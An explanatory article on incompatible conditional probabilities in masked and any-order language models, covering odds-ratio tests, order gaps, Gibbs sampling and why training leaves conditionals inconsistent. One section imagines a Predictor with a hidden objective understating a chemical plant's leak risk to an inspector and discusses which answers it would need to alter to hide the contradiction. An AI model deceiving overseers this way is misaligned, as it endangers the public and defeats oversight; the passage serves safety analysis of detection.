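# Incompatible conditional probabilities in masked and any-order models, and what they imply for detecting hidden objectives

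## Models that answer any question, and why their consistency matters

A set of conditional probabilities is incompatible when no single assignment of probabilities to every combination of outcomes could produce all of them. Suppose a weather service puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60 percent, but at 10 percent if the wind turns west and 10 percent if it does not. These three figures cannot all be right, because a 10 percent chance in both cases means a 10 percent chance overall.

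Some widely used neural networks routinely give probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. These networks take in some of the words of a text, or some of the facts of a situation, and return probabilities for the rest. Because any part can be left blank, one network can answer an enormous number of questions about the same text or situation, and nothing forces its answers to agree. This inconsistency affects how well the networks generate text. It also matters for AI safety, because one prominent proposal for keeping a network honest relies partly on its answers being consistent.

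### Joint distributions, conditionals and the chain rule

Take a sentence that opens with two words. The first is "brown" or "white" and the second is "cats" or "dogs", a set of options that Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, use as a test case. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values of a set of variables. Here the variables are the two words, and the probabilities (invented for illustration) might look like this:

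| | cats | dogs | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| brown | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| white | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A conditional is the probability of some variables given the values of others. To find the probability of "cats" given "brown", keep only the "brown" row and divide the entry for "cats" by the row's total: 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The chain rule runs this calculation backwards and rebuilds a joint probability from conditionals:

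P(brown, cats) = P(brown) × P(cats | brown) = 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3

The rule works equally well from the other end of the phrase:

P(brown, cats) = P(cats) × P(brown | cats) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

The two products have to match, since both recover the same cell of the same table.

Suppose the four numbers come from separate estimates instead of the table. *CONTESTS* (2024), a paper on testing language models for consistency, gives a toy example with two words, each either "yes" or "no". One pair of estimates gives the second word a 0.9 chance of being "yes", and the first word a 0.9 chance of being "yes" if the second is. Another pair gives the first word a 0.1 chance of being "yes", and the second word a 0.1 chance if the first is "yes". Multiplying the first pair gives the phrase "yes yes" a probability of 0.81, while multiplying the other pair gives 0.01. Each of the four numbers is a valid probability,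 but no joint distribution can produce all of them.

Conditionals are compatible if they can all come from one joint distribution, and incompatible otherwise. A model is incoherent if no joint distribution fits all its answers. One useful measure of the mismatch is the order gap, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities a model gives the same values when it predicts them in two different orders. In the "yes yes" case the gap is log 81, or about 4.4 in natural logarithms. In the table of cats and dogs it is zero. *Path-Dependent Denoising* (Kim, 2026) calls this quantity "curl" and bases an analysis of text generators on it. A gap of zero shows only that the two orders give the same probability, which may still be wrong.

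### One reading order, or all of them

Most well-known language models, including OpenAI's GPT series, work from left to right. Given the text so far, such a model returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying these probabilities by the chain rule gives the probability of the whole text, so they determine the joint distribution. Young and colleagues show this by counting. The four probabilities in the table must sum to 1, so the table has three free numbers. A left-to-right model supplies exactly three: the probability of "brown", the probability of "cats" after "brown", and the probability of "cats" after "white". Any three values between 0 and 1 determine exactly one table, so the model's answers cannot contradict each other, even if the network is untrained and its weights are random.

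A left-to-right model doesn't directly output the probability of the first word given the second. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (Taguchi, 2026) describes how to compute it by scoring every complete sentence that differs only in the missing word, then rescaling the scores to sum to 1. In the table above, "brown cats" has probability 0.3 and "white cats" has 0.2, so the probability of "brown" given "cats" is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. This answer agrees with the joint distribution because it is computed from it.

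This guarantee covers only strings of text. The probabilities inside a language model measure how likely a continuation is, not whether a claim is true. This distinction is central to *The Case for Scientist AI* from LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. A chatbot can tell one user that rain is likely and another that it is unlikely, even if its distribution over texts is consistent.

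A masked language model is trained to predict hidden tokens from the tokens that remain on either side. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its successor RoBERTa use one blank for each hidden token. T5, also from Google, uses one blank for a run of several tokens. In its training, the blanks cover 15 percent of the text, in runs that average three tokens. *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) points out that the network learns only an approximation to the true conditional for each pattern of blanks. The network has no joint probability table to keep these approximations consistent with one another.

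The same counting shows how much room this leaves for disagreement. In the two-word case, a masked model gives four free numbers when one word is blank and two more when both are, for a total of six, but the joint table has only three. The excess grows with the length of the text. By Young and colleagues' formula, the single-blank questions for a twenty-token text have about twenty times as many free numbers as its joint distribution.

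Any-order models use this flexibility to generate text. The network starts from a row of blanks, fills in one or more, takes the partly finished text as its next input, and continues until no blanks remain. A rule determines the order. The main current kind is the masked diffusion language model, such as LLaDA or Dream, which is trained with anything from a few tokens to all of them hidden. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) explain in *DUEL* that such models learn to predict tokens in every order but generate in just one, often by first revealing the positions where the network is most confident. The chain rule applies to any fixed order, so each order gives a proper probability distribution over texts. But, as Taguchi stresses, these distributions need not agree. A text of ten tokens has 3,628,800 orders even if the model fills only one blank at a time. Changing the rule for choosing positions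 can therefore change the distribution the same network generates from.

Both kinds of model are amortized estimators. A joint distribution over many variables is too big to store. Twenty yes-or-no facts have 1,048,576 combinations, and three hundred have more combinations than the observable universe has atoms. Developers instead train a network on many queries until it can answer any new one in a single pass, so the heavy computation happens only once. The variables need not be words. *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* (2026) groups masked language models with masked autoencoders, which reconstruct the hidden parts of an input such as an image, and notes that the conditionals such models learn need not be compatible. According to Kim, this is because compatibility requires exact equalities between the answers to different queries, and nothing in the architecture of an ordinary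 network enforces them.

### The Scientist AI Predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed "Scientist AI", a safety-critical system built around an estimator of this kind, as an alternative to AI agents that plan and act on their own. LawZero is now developing it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies the estimator, called the Predictor, in detail. The Predictor takes a statement and some context and returns a probability that the statement is true. In LawZero's example, it gives rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 a probability of 0.05. The target for every answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a broad range of possible explanations of the world and updating on a fixed body of data. All the targets come from one posterior,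 and so from one joint distribution. The designers intend the Predictor to have no goals. Its training data record most text as the fact that somebody made a claim, which should lead the network to explain what people say instead of imitating them. No training signal may depend on what happens in the world as a result of an answer. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor "honest" in a narrow sense, meaning that its answers are calibrated and serve no strategy, though they can still be mistaken. They want to avoid a hidden objective, a goal that shapes a model's answers and that its developers did not specify and cannot see in its stated outputs.

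### What a contradiction might reveal

Suppose that a Predictor acquired a hidden objective that favours keeping a certain chemical plant open, and an inspector asks how likely a leak is this year. The network's other answers put the chance that a valve fails at 0.2, the chance of a leak if it fails at 0.9, and the chance of a leak if it holds at 0.05. These imply a leak probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. If the network reports 0.02 instead, anyone who asks all four questions can see that the answers are inconsistent. Changing one of the three supporting answers would not hide this, because even a valve that never fails leaves a 0.05 chance of a leak, and setting either of the other two numbers to zero still leaves the total above 0.02. At least two of them have to change, and each is connected to further questions, for instance about inspection records or the failure rate of the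 same valve at other plants.

Bengio and colleagues use this interdependence to argue that dangerous Predictors should be rare, because a harmful plan would need coordinated errors across many queries. Their design also includes an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate. They argue that a rationale that looks plausible but does not support its conclusion must violate the consistency constraints among the probabilities of those statements, and training penalises the violation. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, expect that explicit reasoning of this sort "makes goals harder to hide, and easier to discover". These claims about training and inspectable explanations are a short step from a detector that asks a network many related questions and treats answers that fit no joint distribution as a sign of a hidden objective.

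However, networks with no apparent objective fail the same check. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports incompatible conditionals in all five masked models tested, including BERT and RoBERTa, and none in the left-to-right model GPT-2. The mismatch can also change a model's final answer. Young and colleagues report that two ways of placing the blanks in the same multiple-choice question led UL2-20B, a large masked model, to different answers 14 percent of the time.

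Bengio and colleagues write that in practice the Predictor "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution", and they describe a neural network's fast, single-pass answers as potentially incoherent. Kim proves that a masked diffusion model that had learned every conditional perfectly would have no order gap, and attributes the gaps in real models to causes such as limited capacity, incomplete coverage of the possible patterns of blanks, and imperfect training. None of these causes involves a goal, so approximation error alone produces baseline incoherence, the incoherence found in a model that has no hidden objective.

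If the answers about the valve are inconsistent, the network may therefore have a stake in the plant, or it may merely be inexact. Either kind of network could put the chance of a leak at 2 percent when its other answers imply 22 percent. How much can the inspector learn from the contradiction alone about which kind gave the answer?

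## When a set of conditionals fits one joint distribution

The inspector's check on the valve was a single equation, which required the chance of a leak to equal a weighted sum of two other chances. A network that fills in blanks must satisfy a very large number of equations like this one for its conditionals to fit one joint distribution. Most of the theory is decades older than these networks, and two yes-or-no variables are enough to show nearly all of it by hand.

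### Counting the equations

Suppose a text has L positions, each holding one of V possible tokens. There are V^L such texts and their probabilities sum to 1, so a joint distribution has V^L − 1 free numbers. If one token is hidden, the other L − 1 positions can hold V^(L−1) combinations. For each combination, the model returns V probabilities that sum to 1, so V − 1 of them are free. Any of the L positions can be hidden, so the one-blank conditionals have L × V^(L−1) × (V − 1) free numbers in total, or L(V^L − V^(L−1)).

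For two yes-or-no variables, as counted earlier, the conditionals have four numbers and the joint has three. Every compatible set of conditionals comes from some choice of the joint's three numbers, so the compatible sets form a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space, defined by one equation. Four separately estimated numbers will almost never satisfy that equation exactly, so measuring how far off they are is more informative than checking whether they are off at all.

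With more variables or more possible values, the conditionals must satisfy more equations to fit one joint distribution. Two positions with V possible tokens each give (V − 1)² equations, which is about 900 million for a vocabulary of 30,000. Three yes-or-no variables give five, because the one-blank conditionals have 12 free numbers and the joint has 7.

Any-order models must also make predictions when several variables are blank. A model that predicts one variable at a time, given any subset of the others, has L(V − 1)(V + 1)^(L−1) free numbers for L variables with V possible values each. For ten yes-or-no variables that is 196,830, while the joint distribution has 1,023. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2022), in *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way*, call this redundancy, because the model defines the same distribution in several ways. They reduce it by training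 on a smaller set of conditionals.

### The odds-ratio condition

The single equation for two yes-or-no variables concerns odds, meaning the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite. Call the variables x1 and x2, and write P(1,0) for the probability that x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. If x2 is 1, the odds that x1 is 1 are P(x1=1 | x2=1) / P(x1=0 | x2=1). Both of these conditionals are a joint probability divided by P(x2=1). That total cancels and leaves P(1,1) / P(0,1). If x2 is 0, the odds are P(1,0) / P(0,0) by the same reasoning. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio:

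P(1,1) × P(0,0) / (P(0,1) × P(1,0))

The conditionals of x2 given x1 lead to the same expression, so the two pairs of conditionals must give the same odds ratio. This means the association between x1 and x2 must be equally strong in both directions.

Suppose a model gives these four answers:

- P(x1=1 | x2=1) = 0.8 and P(x1=1 | x2=0) = 0.2
- P(x2=1 | x1=1) = 0.6 and P(x2=1 | x1=0) = 0.3

The answers about x1 have odds of 4 and 1/4, so their odds ratio is 16. The answers about x2 have odds of 1.5 and 3/7, so their odds ratio is 3.5. No joint distribution can have both odds ratios.

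The equation shows that the four answers are incompatible, but not which one is wrong. Lowering P(x2=1 | x1=0) from 0.3 to 3/35, about 0.086, raises the second ratio to 16 and makes all four compatible. The joint distribution is then P(1,1) = 12/55, P(1,0) = 8/55, P(0,1) = 3/55 and P(0,0) = 32/55. Changing any one of the other three answers instead could also make them compatible. For instance, lowering P(x1=1 | x2=1) from 0.8 to about 0.47 brings the first ratio down to 3.5, which matches the second.

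*On the Inconsistencies of Conditionals Learned by Masked Language Models* (2022), an early draft of the study by Young and colleagues, applies this condition to pairs of words and credits it to a 1989 paper by the statisticians Barry Arnold and James Press. Arnold, Castillo and Sarabia (2001), in *Conditionally Specified Distributions*, state the theorem for variables of any kind and suspect that it is much older than 1989. Take a proposed conditional for x given y and another for y given x, and divide the first by the second. A joint distribution exists if and only if three things hold:

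- The two conditionals are zero in the same places.
- The ratio splits into a function of x times a function of y.
- The function of x has a finite total.

The reason for the split is that both conditionals contain the same joint probability. It cancels in the division and leaves P(x) / P(y). In the example the ratios are:

| | x2 = 1 | x2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33 | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.50 |
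| x1 = 0 | 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67 | 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14 |

If each entry in a table is a row factor times a column factor, the rows are proportional. Here the left entry is 2.67 times the right one in the top row and 0.58 times in the bottom row, so no single joint distribution fits these conditionals.

The requirement about zeros matters because zeros can leave the joint undetermined. Suppose x1 and x2 always agree, so that P(x1=1 | x2=1) is 1 and P(x1=1 | x2=0) is 0, and the same holds with the variables swapped. These conditionals are compatible, but they fit a joint that puts 99 percent of its weight on (1,1) just as well as one that puts 1 percent there. *Compatibility of Finite Discrete Conditional Distributions* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2010) handles such cases by rearranging the table of ratios into separate blocks, and gives exact conditions for a joint to exist and for it to be unique.

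Neural networks normally give every token some probability above zero, which removes the exact version of this problem but leaves an approximate one. Suppose P(1,0) and P(0,1) are each 0.0005. If the remaining probability is split evenly between (1,1) and (0,0), P(1,1) is 0.4995. If it is split three to one in favor of (1,1), P(1,1) is about 0.749, but no conditional changes by more than 0.001. A model's one-blank predictions could thus be fully compatible and almost perfect while the model is still badly wrong about how often each kind of text occurs. *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* studies how the choice of blanks in training affects recovery of the true joint. It describes a failure called mode blindness, which can occur even when all of a model's conditionals come from one coherent joint.

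### What resampling settles on

Gibbs sampling is a standard way to draw from a joint distribution using only its conditionals. It starts with any values, redraws x1 from its conditional given the current x2, redraws x2 given the new x1, and repeats. If the conditionals are compatible and all above zero, the long-run frequencies match the joint.

The procedure runs just as smoothly on the incompatible answers above. Let p be the long-run chance that x1 is 1, and r the chance that x2 is 1. Redrawing x1 gives p = 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r), and redrawing x2 gives r = 0.6p + 0.3(1 − p). The solution is p = 0.463 and r = 0.439. But the frequencies of the four combinations depend on when someone looks:

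| Moment | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after redrawing x2 | 0.278 | 0.185 | 0.161 | 0.376 |
| Just after redrawing x1 | 0.351 | 0.112 | 0.088 | 0.449 |

Both rows give x1 and x2 the same overall frequencies, but the association between the variables is stronger in the lower row, where the odds ratio is 16, than in the upper row, where it is 3.5. The odds ratios differ because each redraw replaces the existing association with the one in its own conditional. Arnold and colleagues describe this effect in general and advise checking compatibility before running a Gibbs sampler.

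In a comment published with their survey, the statistician Julian Besag suggests redrawing the variables in random order to get a single joint distribution. In the example, this distribution is the average of the two rows, with P(1,1) = 0.315. But it matches neither set of the model's conditionals. It implies P(x1=1 | x2=1) = 0.717, where the model gave 0.8, and P(x2=1 | x1=1) = 0.679, where the model gave 0.6.

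Sana and colleagues study this random-order procedure on masked language models and prove that it has exactly one long-run distribution if every conditional is above zero. They also prove that if a compatible joint exists, the process is reversible, meaning that a long-run recording of it would look statistically the same played backwards. The incompatible example is not reversible. In one loop, x2 switches on, then x1 switches on, then x2 switches off, then x1 switches off. These four redraws have probabilities 0.3, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8, with a product of 0.0768. In the opposite direction, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7, with a product of 0.0168. The process therefore goes around the loop more often in the first direction, and the ratio of the two products is 4.57, which is 16 divided by 3.5.

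Incompatible conditionals can mislead researchers who study a model's biases. They often blank out one word and compare the probabilities the model gives to two candidates. If the conditionals fit one joint distribution, the ratio of those probabilities equals the ratio of the two completed texts' long-run frequencies. Sana and colleagues point out that if no such joint exists, the bias in a one-blank test may differ from the bias in text the model generates by repeated redrawing.

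### Incompatible conditionals in ordinary statistics

Statisticians have long worked with mismatched conditionals, often on purpose. *Dependency Networks for Inference, Collaborative Filtering, and Data Visualization* (Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues, 2000) introduced a model with one conditional distribution for each variable, given the variables that bear on it. The better-known Bayesian network also has one conditional per variable, but it forbids the loops that a dependency network allows, so its variables can be put in an order and the chain rule yields a joint distribution. According to Besag, Heckerman's team derived the conditionals from data without regard to compatibility and called the Gibbs sampler that uses them a "pseudo-Gibbs" sampler. He warned that the theoretical properties of such samplers were largely unknown.

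A masked language model fits this description closely. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (Torroba Hennigen and Kim, 2023) treats BERT's one-blank conditionals as a dependency network in which each token depends on all the others. *CONTESTS* notes that banning loops is enough to guarantee a joint distribution, but it is not necessary. A network with loops can still be compatible if its conditionals happen to agree, or if they were all derived from the same joint distribution.

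The most routine use of incompatible conditionals is to fill gaps in survey data, by a method usually called imputation by chained equations. In another comment on the survey by Arnold and colleagues, Andrew Gelman and T. E. Raghunathan describe the New York City Social Indicators Survey, in which some respondents did not report their family income and others did not say whether they received welfare benefits. Each item helps to predict the other. The method starts from guesses, predicts the missing incomes from everything else, then predicts the missing welfare answers from everything else, including the new incomes, and repeats. Each prediction uses its own regression, normal for income and logistic for the yes-or-no welfare item.

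Gelman and Raghunathan say that conditionals built this way will in general fit no single joint distribution when the data are discrete or bounded, or the relationships are nonlinear. They call the procedure the "notorious 'inconsistent Gibbs' algorithm" because its output depends on the order of the updates and on when the updating stops. They still defend it because it splits one problem in many variables into many problems in one variable, and each regression can account for oddities in the data, such as incomes that are exactly zero, that a joint model would have to smooth over. But they think the joint distribution has to be the end point when the aim is to model some aspect of nature. Their defence therefore applies to filling in missing survey answers but not to a system such as the Scientist AI Predictor, whose answers are all supposed to come from one posterior.

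They also give an example of a more severe failure. Let x1 be normally distributed around x2 with variance 1, and x2 be normally distributed around x1 with variance 1. These conditionals pass the odds-ratio test, because they are identical and their ratio is 1 everywhere. But a function that equals 1 everywhere has an infinite total, so the last condition in the theorem fails. Repeatedly redrawing x1 and x2 produces a random walk whose spread grows without limit. James Hobert and George Casella wrote about Gibbs sampling with such "improper" distributions in a 1998 paper, which Kim lists as background to the order gap. Texts of a fixed length over a finite vocabulary avoid this problem, because a finite table always has a finite total.

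### Longer texts and the rebuilding of a joint

In a longer text, the odds-ratio condition applies to any two positions while everything else stays fixed. Sana and colleagues turn it into what they call the rectangle test. The test chooses a replacement token for each of two positions and compares the two orders of making the replacements. For each order, it adds up the log-ratios of the model's conditional probabilities for the new and old tokens at each step. If a compatible joint exists, both sums equal the log-ratio between the probabilities of the final and original texts, so their difference is zero. In the two-variable example, going from (0,0) to (1,1) by changing x1 first gives log(0.2/0.8) + log(0.6/0.4) = −0.98. Changing x2 first gives log(0.3/0.7) + log(0.8/0.2) = 0.54. The sums differ by 1.52, which is the logarithm of 4.57.

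Any rectangle that fails to close proves that no joint exists. If every probability is above zero and all rectangles close, the one-blank conditionals do fit a joint. Every route between two texts then gives the same total, so the log-ratios determine each text's probability relative to any other. With three yes-or-no variables, for example, the eight combinations sit at the corners of a cube and the 12 one-blank conditionals sit on its edges. Each of the cube's six faces is a rectangle that must close, but if five close, the sixth does too. That leaves the five equations found by counting.

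The Hammersley-Clifford-Besag theorem uses the same idea to rebuild the joint. We choose any text as a reference point, or pivot, and change another text into it one token at a time. Multiplying the odds of the old token against the new one at each step gives that text's probability relative to the pivot. We then rescale these relative probabilities to sum to 1. With the repaired conditionals and (0,0) as pivot, (1,1) is 4 times as likely as (0,1), which is 3/32 times as likely as (0,0). So (1,1) is 12/32 times as likely as (0,0), which matches their joint probabilities of 12/55 and 32/55.

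As Torroba Hennigen and Kim note, compatible conditionals yield the same joint for every pivot, while incompatible ones do not. With the original answer of 0.3 restored, the pivot (0,0) gives P(1,1) = 0.505 and the pivot (1,1) gives 0.218. The results differ because the second calculation never uses the inconsistent answer.

If no joint fits exactly, we can look for the nearest one. Arnold and colleagues measure the mismatch as the smallest error ε for which some table satisfies, to within ε, every equation linking its cells, its totals and the given conditionals. For the example, ε is about 0.037. Torroba Hennigen and Kim use another method, from Arnold and Gokhale, which finds the joint whose own conditionals diverge least from the model's. In the example, it changes the answers from 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.73, 0.27, 0.67 and 0.23. All four change because the method doesn't take into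 account that only one of them might be wrong. It also takes a lot of computation. For just two blanks in one sentence, Torroba Hennigen and Kim had to run BERT more than 28,000 times.

### The order gap

The one-blank conditionals leave out the questions that an any-order model meets first, when most of the text is still blank. The order gap covers those too. Let S stand for whatever is already visible, and let x and y be two blank positions that will receive the values a and b. Kim defines the gap as:

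log P(x=a | S) + log P(y=b | S, x=a) − log P(y=b | S) − log P(x=a | S, y=b)

The first two terms give the log-probability of filling in x and then y. The last two give it for y and then x.

Suppose the model in the example, when both variables are blank, answers P(x1=1) = 0.5 and P(x2=1) = 0.45. Filling in x1 first gives P(1,1) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Filling in x2 first gives 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36. The full comparison is:

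| | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| x2 first | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Order gap | −0.18 | 0.60 | 0.51 | −0.23 |

Individual gaps can be positive or negative. Kim proves that their average, weighted by the probabilities in the first row, equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two rows, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Here it is about 0.061 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm).

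The order gaps also give the odds-ratio test. Adding the gaps for (1,1) and (0,0) and subtracting those for (1,0) and (0,1) gives −1.52, which is the rectangle mismatch. The all-blank answers cancel out of this sum, so changing them alone cannot bring all four gaps to zero. Making the one-blank answers compatible with each other is not enough by itself either. If P(x2=1 | x1=0) changes to 3/35, the odds ratios agree, but the gap for (1,1) stays at −0.18 because neither order uses that answer to reach (1,1). All four gaps are zero only if the all-blank answers also match the joint, which means P(x1=1) = 4/11 and P(x2=1) = 3/11.

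Kim shows that comparing two orders for a whole text reduces to comparing orders for pairs of tokens. Repeatedly swapping neighbours in an order can turn it into any other order. Each swap changes only two factors in the chain-rule product. The factors before the pair stay the same, and so do those after it, because they condition on the same tokens once both members of the pair are filled in. The log-ratio between the products before and after a swap is therefore a single order gap, and these gaps add up to the log-ratio between the two complete orders.

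For three positions, the orders 1-2-3 and 3-2-1 are three adjacent swaps apart. The path through 2-1-3 and 2-3-1 adds the gap for positions 1 and 2 with nothing visible, the gap for 1 and 3 with position 2 visible, and the gap for 2 and 3 with nothing visible. The path through 1-3-2 and 3-1-2 adds different gaps but gives the same total. Reversing ten positions takes 45 swaps.

Gaps along a path can also cancel. Gaps of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 add up to zero, so the two orders agree on that text even though the model is incoherent. Kim's exact criterion is therefore stricter. If all the conditionals involved are positive, every order gives the same distribution if and only if the gap is zero for every pair of blank positions, every pair of values, and every partial text that could arise along the way.

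Majid, Pukdee and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result for two settings in *On the Consistent Recovery of Joint Distributions from Conditionals*. In the first, every variable is either blank or visible, as with one-blank conditionals. They define a property called path consistency and prove that it is necessary for a joint distribution to exist, so a model that violates it is incoherent. In the second, the model can answer about any subset of variables given any other subset, with the rest omitted from the query. There they prove that two properties, autoregressive consistency and swap consistency, are together necessary and sufficient for a joint distribution to exist.

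The gap is zero for any text whenever a joint exists, so its size is evidence about the model that does the scoring. Taguchi therefore argues against treating the difference between left-to-right and right-to-left scores as a property of the text, such as whether its sentences follow a causal order. Texts can differ only in how much of the model's incompatibility they expose. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (Yao, 2026) found that changing the order shifted the masked diffusion model LLaDA-2.1-mini's score for a whole text by up to 0.49 nats per token.

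Proving incoherence is far easier than ruling it out. A single gap larger than rounding error shows that no joint distribution exists. Ruling out incoherence for ten yes-or-no variables would mean checking 1,180,980 gaps, although many of them follow from the others. A real model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens has too many gaps to check, so a test can cover only a sample of them.

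## Why training leaves the conditionals incompatible

Four numbers picked at random will almost never satisfy the odds-ratio condition. A network's conditional probabilities are related, though, because they all come from one set of weights fitted to one body of text, and that text has a joint distribution. A network that learned every conditional of that distribution perfectly would pass every consistency test. Real training ends short of that, and nothing in the loss makes the remaining errors preserve compatibility.

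### One loss term per question

A masked model's loss for each hidden token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Text is never fully predictable, so the average loss has a floor above zero. The amount by which a model exceeds the floor is its excess loss. *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* writes this as an average over the mask schedule, the rule that sets how often training uses each pattern of blanks:

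excess loss = sum over patterns K of μ(K) × average KL(true conditional ‖ model's conditional)

Here μ(K) is the share of training examples with pattern K, and the inner average runs over the visible parts of real texts.

Take two yes-or-no variables with P(1,1) = 0.4, P(1,0) = 0.2, P(0,1) = 0.1 and P(0,0) = 0.3. Suppose training hides x1 alone, x2 alone or both, each a third of the time. The model then faces six questions:

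| Question | Share of training examples | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| P(x1=1), x2=1 visible | 0.167 | 0.8 |
| P(x1=1), x2=0 visible | 0.167 | 0.4 |
| P(x2=1), x1=1 visible | 0.200 | 0.667 |
| P(x2=1), x1=0 visible | 0.133 | 0.25 |
| P(x1=1), nothing visible | 0.333 | 0.6 |
| P(x2=1), nothing visible | 0.333 | 0.5 |

Each term in the loss depends on only one row. If the model's answers in the first two rows have one odds ratio and its answers in the next two have another, the loss does not penalize the mismatch. The network shares weights across all six questions, so a training step that improves one answer also changes the others, but the loss does not push them toward agreement.

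The same is true of networks that predict continuous values. *Diffusion-free Score Matching for Exact Conditional Sampling* (2026) defines a masked loss for such a network, a squared error averaged over random masks, and notes that this loss does not guarantee that the learned conditionals come from a joint distribution. The paper therefore treats the resulting models as a heuristic baseline.

Developers could tie the model's conditional predictions together during training. Kim suggests sampling pairs of positions and penalising the square of their order gap, scaled by the size of the log-probabilities involved. Each penalty term would then depend on four of the model's predictions. Computing it takes extra passes through the network, and Kim warns that too strong a penalty could suppress asymmetries that help the model.

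### Zero gap at the exact optimum

Suppose that training does reach the optimum, so the model's answer q equals the data's own conditional p for every visible context S and every blank position. Filling in a and then b gives:

q(a | S) × q(b | S, a) = p(a | S) × p(b | S, a) = p(a, b | S)

Filling in b and then a gives:

q(b | S) × q(a | S, b) = p(b | S) × p(a | S, b) = p(a, b | S)

The two products are equal, so the order gap is zero. Kim's proof assumes a network of unlimited capacity and a training scheme that covers all patterns of blanks. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for text generation, where a perfect network that fills in tokens one at a time reproduces the data distribution exactly, whatever order it fills them in.

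The result also requires the choice of blanks to be independent of the hidden tokens, as it is in masked diffusion. If developers hid rare words more often than common ones, a blank would be a clue that the word was rare, and the best predictions would no longer be the conditionals of the text alone.

The proof does not require language to be symmetric. In texts that list two large prime numbers and then their product, the product is easy to compute from the primes, but the primes are much harder to recover from the product. The true conditionals still fit one joint distribution, so a perfect model would have no order gap. A real network might predict the product well from the primes but do little better than guessing in the other direction, which would open a large gap. The direction of the text matters here only because one prediction is harder to learn than the other. Kim therefore argues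 that directional data alone cannot produce a gap.

A nonzero gap therefore proves that a model is short of the optimum, even though nobody knows the true distribution of language. It also sets a minimum error, because if two orders give a text different log-probabilities, at least one of them is wrong by at least half the difference. Yao found a spread of 0.49 nats per token in LLaDA-2.1-mini, so at least one order must be off by more than 0.24 nats per token on average.

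### Small samples and separate samples

Too little data does not by itself make the conditionals incompatible. *CONTESTS* gives the example of a masked model fitted by maximum likelihood to short word sequences of a fixed length. All its conditionals come from the same table of counts, so they fit the joint distribution given by that table, however few texts the model counts.

Suppose ten texts drawn from the distribution above contain (1,1) five times, (1,0) once, (0,1) once and (0,0) three times. For both x1 and x2, the conditionals computed from these counts are 5/6 and 1/4, which give an odds ratio of 15. The true ratio is 6, so the conditionals are badly off, but they are compatible.

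This depends on using every text for every question. Training usually hides a random part of a text each time it appears, so in a short run the model learns to answer different questions from different texts. If the ten texts above had only x1 hidden, and ten more with counts of 4, 2, 1 and 3 had only x2 hidden, the conditionals for x1 would have an odds ratio of 15 and those for x2 a ratio of 6. Repeated passes over the same data reduce this mismatch, because each text eventually appears with many different parts hidden.

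### An error that favors nothing

Now let a model learn the true conditionals and then err in the most even-handed way possible, by moving every answer one-fifth of the way to 0.5. The four one-blank answers change from 0.8, 0.4, 0.667 and 0.25 to 0.74, 0.42, 0.633 and 0.30. The odds ratios were both 6. They become:

- from the answers about x1: (0.74 / 0.26) / (0.42 / 0.58) = 3.93
- from the answers about x2: (0.633 / 0.367) / (0.30 / 0.70) = 4.03

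No joint distribution fits these answers, even though the error favors no outcome and applies the same way to all four questions. Label smoothing, a common training method, can produce this error even when the loss is fully minimized. It replaces each correct answer in training with a mixture of that answer and a uniform guess. When the uniform guess has a fifth of the weight, exactly these shrunken answers give the lowest loss.

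The same shrinkage would be harmless if it applied to the joint table. Moving each cell one-fifth of the way to 0.25 gives 0.37, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.29, a valid joint with an odds ratio of 3.93 in both directions. Its conditionals are slightly above the model's: P(x2=1 | x1=1) is 0.638 rather than 0.633, and P(x2=1 | x1=0) is 0.310 rather than 0.30. They differ because smoothing the table distorts the conditionals less for common contexts, here x1=1, than for rare ones, while the model distorts them all by the same proportion.

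If the two all-blank answers also shrink, from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.58 and 0.5, the model's distribution diverges from the truth by 0.0047 nats when x1 is filled in first and 0.0054 nats when x2 is filled in first. Kim shows that each order's divergence is the sum of the model's errors on the contexts that the order passes through. Averaged over real data, the order gap is the difference between the two divergences, about 0.0006 nats. The gap is much smaller than either divergence because the errors are nearly the same in both orders, and a consistency test detects only the part of the error that differs between them.

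### Model families that cannot be compatible

Kim lists several causes of order gaps in real networks, and finite capacity is the easiest to see. A 128-token text has 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) patterns of blanks, each with a vast number of possible visible contexts. No network can store an answer for every combination, so it must use general rules that fit some cases better than others. *CONTESTS* also cites earlier work showing that the final step of most language models, which turns a single vector into probabilities for the whole vocabulary, cannot produce some distributions.

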